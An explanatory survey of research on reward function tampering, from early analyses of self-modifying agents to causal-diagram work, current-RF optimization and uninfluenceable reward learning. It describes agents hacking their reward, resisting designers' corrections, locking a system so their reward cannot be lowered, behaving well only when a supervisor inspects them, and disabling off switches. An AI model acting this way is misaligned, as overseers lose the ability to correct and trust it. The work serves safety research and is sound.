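# Reward function tampering: agents that rewrite the reward function they are scored by

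## What reward function tampering is, and its first analyses (2007 to 2016)

Reward function tampering is a failure in which a reinforcement learning agent raises its score by changing the software that computes the score, or the feedback that trains that software, instead of doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) defined the problem precisely in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, but the worry behind it is older. Anyone who designs a program that can rewrite itself has to explain why it would not replace its goal with a trivial one. Between 2007 and 2016, a handful of theorists answered that the program should judge every rewrite by the goal it has before the rewrite. Agents that almost follow this rule can still fail badly.

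Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent uses reward to learn or plan. At each time step the world is in some state, such as the position on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far, and the agent aims to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. When the interaction has no fixed end, theorists usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This gives more weight to earlier rewards and keeps the total finite. If no single reward exceeds 1, the largest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

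### Definition and neighbouring problems

A working system needs something to compute the reward, which textbooks take as given. This is typically a program on a nearby computer or a model trained on human feedback. That program or model is the implemented reward function, and it can change while the agent runs. The intended reward function is the one that would encourage the task the designer wants done, and it may exist only in the designer's head. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. As long as the implemented function matches the intended one and receives accurate information, pursuing observed reward gets the task done. But the agent optimizes only the observed reward, and nothing in that objective favours keeping the two functions matched.

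Everitt, Hutter and colleagues define tampering in terms of the user's assumptions. The user assumes, explicitly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that under them the implemented reward function will at least eventually match the intended one. Typical conditions are that the agent does not change the reward function's source code or interfere with the feedback used to train that function. The agent tampers when it influences the implemented reward function by breaking one of these conditions.

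This definition has to be slightly roundabout because plenty of legitimate behaviour also influences the reward function. For example, a robot that does something silly in front of its owner may prompt the owner to correct its rewards, which is how the arrangement should work. A description of states, actions and rewards is therefore not enough to identify tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are not allowed.

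Three cases from the 2021 paper show the range of reward function tampering. Some versions of Super Mario contain a real bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves, and a hypothetical capable agent could use it to set the score directly. The second case is a real experiment from 1954, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep. The reward function in this case is part of the brain. In the third case, which is entirely hypothetical, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

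Two related problems leave the reward function unchanged. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information that the function receives about the world. The 2021 paper gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In reward gaming, the function and its inputs are both intact, but the function is badly specified and the agent exploits the flaw. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* gives the example of a boat-race game in which the agent found a loophole in the reward specification. However, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe input tampering as a special kind of reward gaming, in which false information produces an undeserved reward.

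Most readers will probably know all this as "wireheading", but authors use that word for different things. The word comes from the rat experiments. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) reserve it for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, and state that this is not self-modification. They leave it to a companion paper by Everitt and Hutter, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The 2021 paper, which shares two authors with the first, notes that tampering with the reward program or its output "is sometimes called wireheading". A result about "wireheading" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which part of the system the agent interferes with.

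### Self-rewriting programs and the preservation of goals

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues judge that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Gödel Machines* (2003, with a later version in 2007) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that holds its goal. The machine runs an ordinary problem solver, which need not be any good, alongside a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial code and the utility function, which is the formula that measures how well the machine is doing. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting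 for alternatives the search might still find.

In a list of frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber considered whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises big rewards in the near future. He answered that it could not, because the machine must first prove that the switch is useful according to its present utility function. Later work calls this idea current-RF optimization (RF for reward function).

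But this protection is limited, because the typical utility function in *Gödel Machines* is the expected sum of future reward inputs, and the machine may pursue those inputs in any way its axioms allow. Schmidhuber notes that in some "uninteresting" environments, the way to maximize reward is to repeat one pleasure-giving action forever, as fast as possible. In such environments, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

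Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption. His informal argument is that changing a system's goal alters everything it does afterwards, and nearly any such change would be disastrous as judged by its current goal. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books.

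He allowed a few exceptions. An agent might, for instance, have a goal that refers to its own stored utility function, or it might delete part of that function to save storage. It might also add a preference for retaliation, to deter an opponent who can inspect its goals.

The same talk describes a chess robot with a register that counts the games it has won. If the robot's utility function amounts to "make this register as big as possible", it does better by running a subprogram that increments the register than by playing chess. Omohundro holds that the problem does not arise if the function concerns what the designer wants to happen in the world. But the robot still needs some way of finding out what has happened in the world, and it could corrupt that too.

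In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied both self-modification and tampering with observations, using mathematical models based on AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) gave several kinds of agent the ability to modify their own code. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) added a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. If the box can supply a constant reward of 1 and honest interaction averages less, an agent that is sufficiently confident that the box exists does better by using it. Three of the four kinds of agent they studied, including the reinforcement learner, use the box, and only the knowledge-seeking agent does not.

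Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learners in the same year. According to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Dewey argued that such agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not they accomplish what their designers intended. Dewey proposed agents that keep a pool of candidate utility functions and weight them by evidence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with a box that emits a score. An agent that tries to maximize the box's output has a motive to hack the box, while an agent that applies a utility function directly to the observations it expects does not.

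Bill Hibbard's main concern was the delusion box, but he also asked whether an agent that is safe from self-delusion might rewrite its utility function and become unsafe. His Proposition 4 formalizes what Schmidhuber and Omohundro had claimed. Hibbard models a policy as outputting both an action and the next policy at every step. He assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes policy only for a strict gain. Under these assumptions, the optimal agent always selects itself as its successor. The proof is by contradiction. If some other policy were strictly better, it would still be strictly better after some next observation. But the optimal agent already picks the best available pair of action and successor at that point.

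Hibbard's result assumes that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, which settles every tie in favour of staying the same. The result therefore establishes that one optimal policy does not modify itself, but it does not exclude other policies that do and are equally optimal by the agent's reckoning.

### Three ways to value a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues closed that gap and identified which assumptions the goal-preservation argument rests on. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They let the agent make any modification at any time, deliberately exaggerating what a real agent could do, because a guarantee that holds for such an agent should also hold for weaker ones. They also assume that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about the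 world depend on which modifications the agent has made. So the utility function contains no penalty for self-modification, and the agent stays free to make useful changes, such as speeding up its code.

The agents differ only in how they value an action. Here u₁ is the utility function in place when the agent chooses, and u₂ is the one its action installs. Likewise, π₁ and π₂ are the policies before and after the action. The history once the world has responded is h, V is the value of everything later, and E is the average over possible responses. All utilities lie between 0 and 1.

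| Agent | Value of an action | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u₂(h) + γ·V(h, π₁)] | Promotes it | Agent that cares only for survival |
| Ignorant | E[u₁(h) + γ·V(h, π₁)] | Indifferent | Damage to itself |
| Realistic | E[u₁(h) + γ·V(h, π₂)] | Discourages it | Resists modification |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Theorem 14 shows that it is therefore optimal for the agent to install a utility function that returns 1 in every situation. Every later step then scores 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better because utilities are capped at 1. The hedonistic agent in the table expects to keep following its present policy, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that the result also holds for a variant that correctly predicts how its later selves will act.

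The ignorant agent correctly scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that future as though its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever modification it makes. Designers who picture the agent as separate from the world it acts on typically end up with this kind of agent. Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent equally values two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in one self-modification. The modification does not affect the predicted actions, the predicted responses of the world, or the utility function that scores them, so the agent has no reason either to tamper or to avoid tampering. It also gives no weight to accidents such as one of the paper's examples of self-modification, in which a Mars rover runs itself into a rock and damages its computer.

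Only the realistic agent gets both parts right, because it uses the present utility function and predicts that the policy it installs will be the one that acts. Everitt, Filan and colleagues concede that its good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the original utility function, which the realistic agent maximizes. Showing that the guarantee holds through a long series of policy changes, in which each policy picks the next, does require a proof.

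Theorem 16 provides this guarantee, and its proof is by induction. Suppose the policy in charge at some step still acts optimally by u₁, and a candidate successor would act suboptimally after at least one possible response from the world. The agent gives every possible response a positive probability, so the candidate's expected value is strictly lower than that of keeping the original policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects the candidate, and the next policy is also optimal by u₁. This improves on Hibbard's result because it holds however the agent breaks ties, so every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, if any. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor may still contain bad instructions for histories that never occur.

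A chess example in the paper illustrates the difference between the agents. An agent plays through a text interface by submitting moves such as "Knight F3", and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its initial utility function is the latest reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the agent's utility function to always return 1.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and, using invented figures, that the average reward per step is 0.6 under ordinary play and 0.1 under play by a successor whose utility is always 1, so that every move is equally good to it. In the formal model, the agent can make the modification without giving up a move.

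The hedonistic agent values the command at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and ordinary play at 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it issues the command. Afterwards it has nothing to gain from chess and only has to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep playing good chess after the change, so it values both options at 6 and might choose either. The realistic agent predicts that it would play carelessly after the change, values that play at 0.1 × 10 = 1 under the old function, and does not issue the command. The exact figures do not matter as long as the successor plays worse chess. The realistic agent ignores the 10 because that value comes from a utility function it does not yet have.

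Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out a gap in this example in a footnote. Theorem 16 shows that the agent will not change its utility function, but this leaves open whether it will change the chess program that sends the rewards. An agent whose fixed goal is "the latest reward received" has an incentive to make that program report a win. By the 2021 definition, the chess program is plausibly the implemented reward function, and rewriting it would be a clear case of reward function tampering. The theorem therefore rules out such tampering only if the agent judges the future by the reward function itself, and not by a rule for reading whatever number comes out of it. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list the case of an agent that has to learn this as an important next step.

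The 2016 paper notes that the guarantee has drawbacks even where it holds. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goal through changes to its utility function will modify itself to stop learning. If its designers make it explore by sometimes taking actions that look inferior, it may remove the exploration.

The most serious problem concerns corrigibility, an agent's readiness to accept correction. Designers who discover that they specified u₁ wrongly will want to replace it, but the replacement is a loss as measured by u₁, so the agent resists. Omohundro's chess robot does the same in a later essay, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). It resists being made to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues classify preventing updates to the reward function as a form of reward tampering. By that standard, the realistic agent tampers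 when it keeps its designers from correcting a mistaken goal, even though it never rewrites its own goal for an easy score.

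## The causal analysis and current-RF optimization (2019 to 2021)

Under the 2016 guarantee, an agent could still rewrite the program that sends its reward, or resist correction. Everitt and Hutter returned to both problems with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, this time using causal diagrams. Their paper went through several versions. In the one from August 2019, Everitt and Hutter are the only authors and thank Kumar and Krakovna, who are co-authors of the final 2021 version.

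Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for an agent that has nothing to gain from tampering with its reward function, however good it becomes at tampering. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to keep working as agents improve, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes (here, the rewards), and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

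*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's later opinions. The algorithm might therefore gain by changing those opinions, perhaps with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user's clicks easier to predict. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user's original opinions, the causal diagram has no arrow from the later opinions to utility. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the algorithm no longer gains from it.

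In general, influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Otherwise, either the agent cannot change X or changing X does not affect any reward.

*Agent Incentives* defines this precisely for diagrams with one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. Let U be total utility, and let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made decision d. Suppose X is set to X_d while the agent's actual decision and all its other effects stay the same. If this changes the expected value of U under every optimal policy, the agent has what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on X. Their Theorem 18 states that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to utility.

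If the path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some set of probabilities and utilities fitting the diagram produces the incentive. The system being analyzed may have different ones. For example, the user's opinions might affect clicks so weakly that the best choice of posts is the same with or without that effect. An analyst can therefore rule out an instrumental goal if the diagram's arrows are correct, but can't use the diagram to prove that an agent has one or to measure how strong an incentive is.

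The method also treats the system as an agent that optimizes its reward. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", since a trained system may receive no reward. They use the fiction because it can still predict behaviour, but concede that it tends to hide problems caused by limited rationality.

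### A reward function inside the world

The standard model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function is normally outside this process, so actions cannot change it. To model tampering, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues included the reward function in the process.

The full state at each time step t consists of Sₜ, which describes the ordinary contents of the world, and Θₜ, the parameters that determine the current reward function. A fixed formula R takes both and returns a number, so the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* denotes the intended reward function's parameters. The agent can change Θₜ but not Θ*.

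The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. The observed reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area times a diamond parameter, plus the number of rocks there times a rock parameter. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two floor tiles hold the parameters, and the agent flips a parameter between +1 and −1 by standing on its tile. The tiles represent the computer that runs a real robot's reward program.

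In the diagram, the agent's first action A₁ can reach the next reward R₂ in two ways:

- The task path is A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent moves a diamond into the goal area, and the reward function registers it.
- The tampering path is A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent steps on a tile, and the new reward function gives a higher score to whatever is already there.

An agent that maximizes observed reward has no reason to prefer getting that reward by doing the task rather than by tampering. Claim 1 of the paper is therefore that such an agent may have an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward function. The exception is when the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because no change could increase the reward.

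The paper also describes a more realistic but hypothetical case in which an automated system administrator notices a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its reward. The administrator raises the variable far beyond its normal range, then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower the value again.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

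The remedy, current-RF optimization, changes the sum that the agent maximizes. Suppose the agent is making a decision at time k and the episode ends at time m. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

while a current-RF agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The two sums differ only in the index on Θ. In the first, the action at time k can raise all the later terms by changing the later reward functions. In the second, every term uses Θₖ, which was already in place when the agent chose the action, so no directed path leads from the action to Θₖ. The agent would score higher if Θₖ gave higher rewards, but as Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out, it can do little about that.

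This is essentially Schmidhuber's reason why a Gödel machine would not adopt a bogus utility function. In practice, the idea requires that the agent can find out what reward the present function would give to a state it has never visited, which Schmidhuber did not discuss. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this query access. A standard agent doesn't need it because it just waits to receive its reward. A current-RF agent has to predict which states a plan leads to and then score them itself.

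Query access should often be easy to provide, since the reward function is usually a computer program. But the program has to accept states in the agent's representation. In the grid, designers can meet both needs by giving the agent the reward formula and telling it which tiles hold the parameters.

Designers can easily build an agent that appears to use current-RF optimization but doesn't. Many agents plan with a learned model of their environment, and they often learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent steps on the parameter tiles a few times by accident, a good predictor will learn that stepping on the right tile is followed by higher reward, and the agent will start planning to step on it. By contrast, there is no reason for the current reward function to give a state a high score just because somebody has changed the reward function.

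### Planning for a changed goal

A current-RF agent can still work against itself when its reward function changes. Suppose the function rewards both rocks and diamonds at first, and later only diamonds. The agent may carry rocks into the goal area, then carry them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency (TI), and the agent behaves as if a different agent were in charge at each step. The designer has to decide whether the agent should account for this inconsistency when it plans.

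A TI-considering agent takes into account how a change to its reward function would change its later actions. (The 2019 version calls TI-considering agents "TI-aware" and TI-ignoring agents "TI-unaware".) It plans by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last decision under each possible reward function, then using the answer to choose the decision before that, and so on back to the present. In the diagram, a path runs from A₁ to Θ₂, on to the next action A₂, then to the state S₃, and finally to the reward that the original function Θ₁ assigns to S₃. Claim 2 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal of preserving its reward function. That helps against accidents and attackers, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop the designer from changing the function.

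A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function, Θ₁, would govern all its later actions. That assumption is false, so the analysis uses one diagram for the real world and another for the world as the agent models it when planning. In the second diagram, the agent chooses its later action A₂ to serve Θ₁ whatever the later reward function Θ₂ turns out to be, so information about Θ₂ is useless for choosing A₂. Removing the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ leaves no path from Θ₂ to any reward that the agent counts. It follows that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of tampering with its reward function (Claim 3).

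This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read the agent's code. In such a setting, as the paper notes, changing one's reward function can be essential to making a good contract. The agent might install a goal of keeping its promises because the other party will then sign, and the signature is worth something under the old goal.
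- The reward function is uninformative, meaning that the agent cannot learn anything useful about the world by reading it. Suppose instead that a user's update would reveal where a diamond is buried. An agent that wants diamonds then has a reason to provoke the update so that it can read it.
- Rewards are state-based, meaning that the present function scores the ordinary state Sₜ and not which reward function is in place later. A function that gave points for its own replacement would obviously break this.

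### Three agents on the same grid

The differences are easiest to see when the designer has made a mistake. Suppose a grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the designer has reversed the parameters, setting them to −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. The user notices and tries to correct them. The per-step totals in the table are calculated from the reward formula and are not results from the paper.

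| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and brings in everything | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and brings in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring, once corrected | Brings in the diamond and leaves the rocks out | 1 | 1 |

Observed reward ranks the agents in the wrong order, placing the one that does the task last. The TI-considering agent does even worse than the standard agent by the intended measure. It leaves the diamond tile alone because a later self that valued diamonds would bring one in, which would lose it a point under its current reward function. It avoids the user for much the same reason.

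The TI-ignoring agent also starts out collecting rocks, and it does the right thing only because the user reaches and corrects it. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek correction. If the shortest route to a rock crosses a parameter tile, it will walk over the tile and end up with a different goal. If the channel the user sends corrections through breaks, the agent won't repair it.

In a harder case from the paper, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. Its reward function counts diamonds. The agent can predict that the user wants only a million of them and will later change the function to reflect that, but it starts the process anyway because its current function gives more reward for more diamonds. The user can still change the reward function afterwards, but that won't stop the process.

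Designers could try to add the missing caution through the reward function, for instance by penalizing the agent for stepping on the tiles. Whether they can do this reliably outside a small grid is an open question, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that experiments may be the best way to answer it. An agent that protects its goal from accidents but accepts the designer's changes would also need a way to tell the two apart.

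This reverses the 2016 judgment of Everitt, Filan and colleagues, who counted the value function of the "ignorant" agent, a close relative of the TI-ignoring agent, as faulty. They measured success by the utility function the agent started with. If the designer might have got that function wrong, an agent that fails to defend it looks much better. Neither design is best in general, and the choice depends on whether the designer is more worried about damage to a good reward function or about being unable to replace a bad one.

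### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

The choice may also be an accidental by-product of the learning algorithm. The August 2019 version of the paper suggests that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about a policy other than the one they follow, may naturally be TI-ignoring, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they follow, may naturally be TI-considering.

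Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an agent learns on-policy does not determine how it responds to modified actions. They studied agents whose executed actions can differ from the ones their policy selects, for instance because a supervisor steps in. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so interventions don't affect its estimates, and it converges to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Sarsa normally uses the next action that was executed, so it adapts to interventions. But a version of Sarsa that instead draws the next action from its own policy ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, even though it is still on-policy.

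Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most reward, can go further than either. They have an incentive to find policies that avoid oversight or have an internal structure that falsely looks harmless to a supervisor inspecting it.

These results concern changed actions, but they partly carry over to changed reward functions, because a new reward function matters to a TI-considering agent only through the actions it will lead to. They do not protect ordinary Q-learning from the problem in Claim 1, since a Q-learner trained on observed reward still gains from raising that reward.

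### The 2019 experiment

In a blog post, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea on a different grid from the paper's. They borrowed a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the grid state some of the rules and the player can change those rules by pushing the words. Here the words determined whether the agent got reward for diamonds or rocks. The user wanted diamonds, but the grid had more rocks, so the agent could score highest by pushing the reward word first and then collecting rocks.

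The standard agent quickly found this strategy. The current-RF agent did not tamper. It collected less observed reward but did much better at collecting diamonds.

The current-RF agent learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and at each step it maximized whichever one the reward description currently named. This differs from the theory, which describes an agent that plans with a model of the world. If the agent pushed the word by accident, it switched to maximizing rocks, as a TI-ignoring agent should.

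The experiment confirms that changing the objective has the effect the diagrams predict, but only in a case where the designers could list every possible goal in advance and train a value function for each. Most real tasks have no such list. The paper suggests that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert to current-RF optimization and that model-free ones might be harder. It names practical, scalable versions as an important next step.

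### False inputs and mistaken goals

Current-RF optimization protects the reward function but not its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a camera that shows only the nine squares around the agent, and the agent can cover the view with fake pictures of diamonds. Its best plan is to memorize the way to the goal area, cover the camera with diamonds, and walk there without seeing. This plan scores well under the current reward function, which evaluates only what the camera shows. To address this problem, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, so that a picture the agent knows to be fake earns nothing.

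Current-RF optimization also does not correct a reward function that was wrong from the start. The sum that the agent maximizes does not include the intended parameters Θ*, so if Θₖ rewards rocks, the agent will collect rocks until somebody notices and can still change the function. An agent that was uncertain about Θ* and treated the user's feedback as evidence about it would have an incentive to seek correction, which is the idea behind uninfluenceable learning.

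## Other remedies and the first deep learning tests (2020 to 2022)

Both kinds of current-RF agent handle correction badly, because the TI-considering agent resists it and the TI-ignoring agent accepts it without preparing for it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore describe a second approach, uninfluenceable learning, which lets an agent plan for updates without resisting them. The agent infers its reward function from data the user provides, and the designer sets up the inference so that the expected result is the same whatever the agent does.

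### Two ways to learn the intended function

In direct learning, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward, although it never observes the intended parameters Θ*. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and revises these probabilities as data arrives. To do this, it needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each possible user message under each candidate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent considers diamonds and rocks equally likely to be the goal, and that an honest user names the right one 90% of the time. Hearing "diamonds" raises the probability of diamonds to 90%. If the agent forces the user to say "diamonds", the message is equally likely whichever goal is right, so the agent learns nothing and the probability stays at 50%. Forcing the message also does not change what the user wants.

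Claim 4 of the 2021 paper generalizes this. Under assumptions much like those for current-RF agents, the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible.

The weak point is the likelihood, which the designer has to specify. The agent can't learn from experience how the user's messages relate to the intended reward, because it never observes that reward. One common proposal assumes that the user pursues the task more or less rationally, but this assumption doesn't hold for data that the agent has corrupted. In the example above, a likelihood that didn't account for forced messages would raise the agent's confidence to 90% based on a message it had produced itself.

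The other method avoids this problem by having the agent optimize the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy, designed to influence the user as little as possible. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. An agent whose goal is whatever reward function the envelope contains in an hour can write its own. If its goal is instead the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one, because it learns nothing from its own message about what would otherwise have been there.

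According to Claim 5, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that, under that policy, the user would have set the parameters to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The designer doesn't have to supply a likelihood, but the agent has to learn how users update reward functions, and those updates must work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds.

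Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both can lead an agent to ignore a real correction. A direct learner ignores an update that it judges uninformative, and it may misjudge if its likelihood function is bad. A counterfactual agent ignores an update that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both methods also give the agent a reason to seek information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

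### When an agent can steer what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what happens when a learning process falls short of being uninfluenceable. Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker function pays 10 and the doctor function pays 1. How far the child can steer the result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

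- If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, then asking either one gives a 50% chance of each function. The child cannot shift the expected result, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the outcome.
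- If the mother is sure to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes the probability of each reward function, so the agent's actions can only reveal the reward function. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested that being uninfluenceable is like having no effect in any individual case, and being unriggable is like having no effect on average.

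An agent can still manipulate its reward function even if its actions have no effect on that function on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function rewards it if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two possible reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a 50% chance of being used, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

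A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every possible reward function. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 point under either function. A child who knows what both parents would say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind.

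They also trained Q-learning agents on a small grid version of the problem, in which the father is closer than the mother and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent uses a safe policy of going to the mother, so it treats her answer as the correct reward function.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct function | Counterfactual agent |
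|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to get an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids asking. Until it asks, it gives each function a weight of one half, so going straight for the banker's money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it. When all four combinations are possible, it asks the father because he is closer.

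Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore get an uninfluenceable process right in advance, which is awkward because the aim is to allow for mistakes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose an agent that uses uninfluenceable learning to plan for updates but ignores the possibility that the learning process itself might change, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

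### How standard algorithms respond to oversight

To build one of these designs, an engineer usually has to start from an existing learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt also tested their predictions about such algorithms on Q-learning, evolution strategies and both versions of Sarsa.

In their main test, the agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and then whether to complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw gives 1 more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

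Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Q-learning and the Sarsa variant that draws on its own policy chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them. The Sarsa variant that learns from executed actions chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy: complete the task as intended in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that kept getting caught arguably preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

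But ignoring interventions has a drawback. On two other grids, the algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later moves unreliable, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Choosing between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents involves the same trade-off.

### Feedback the agent can move

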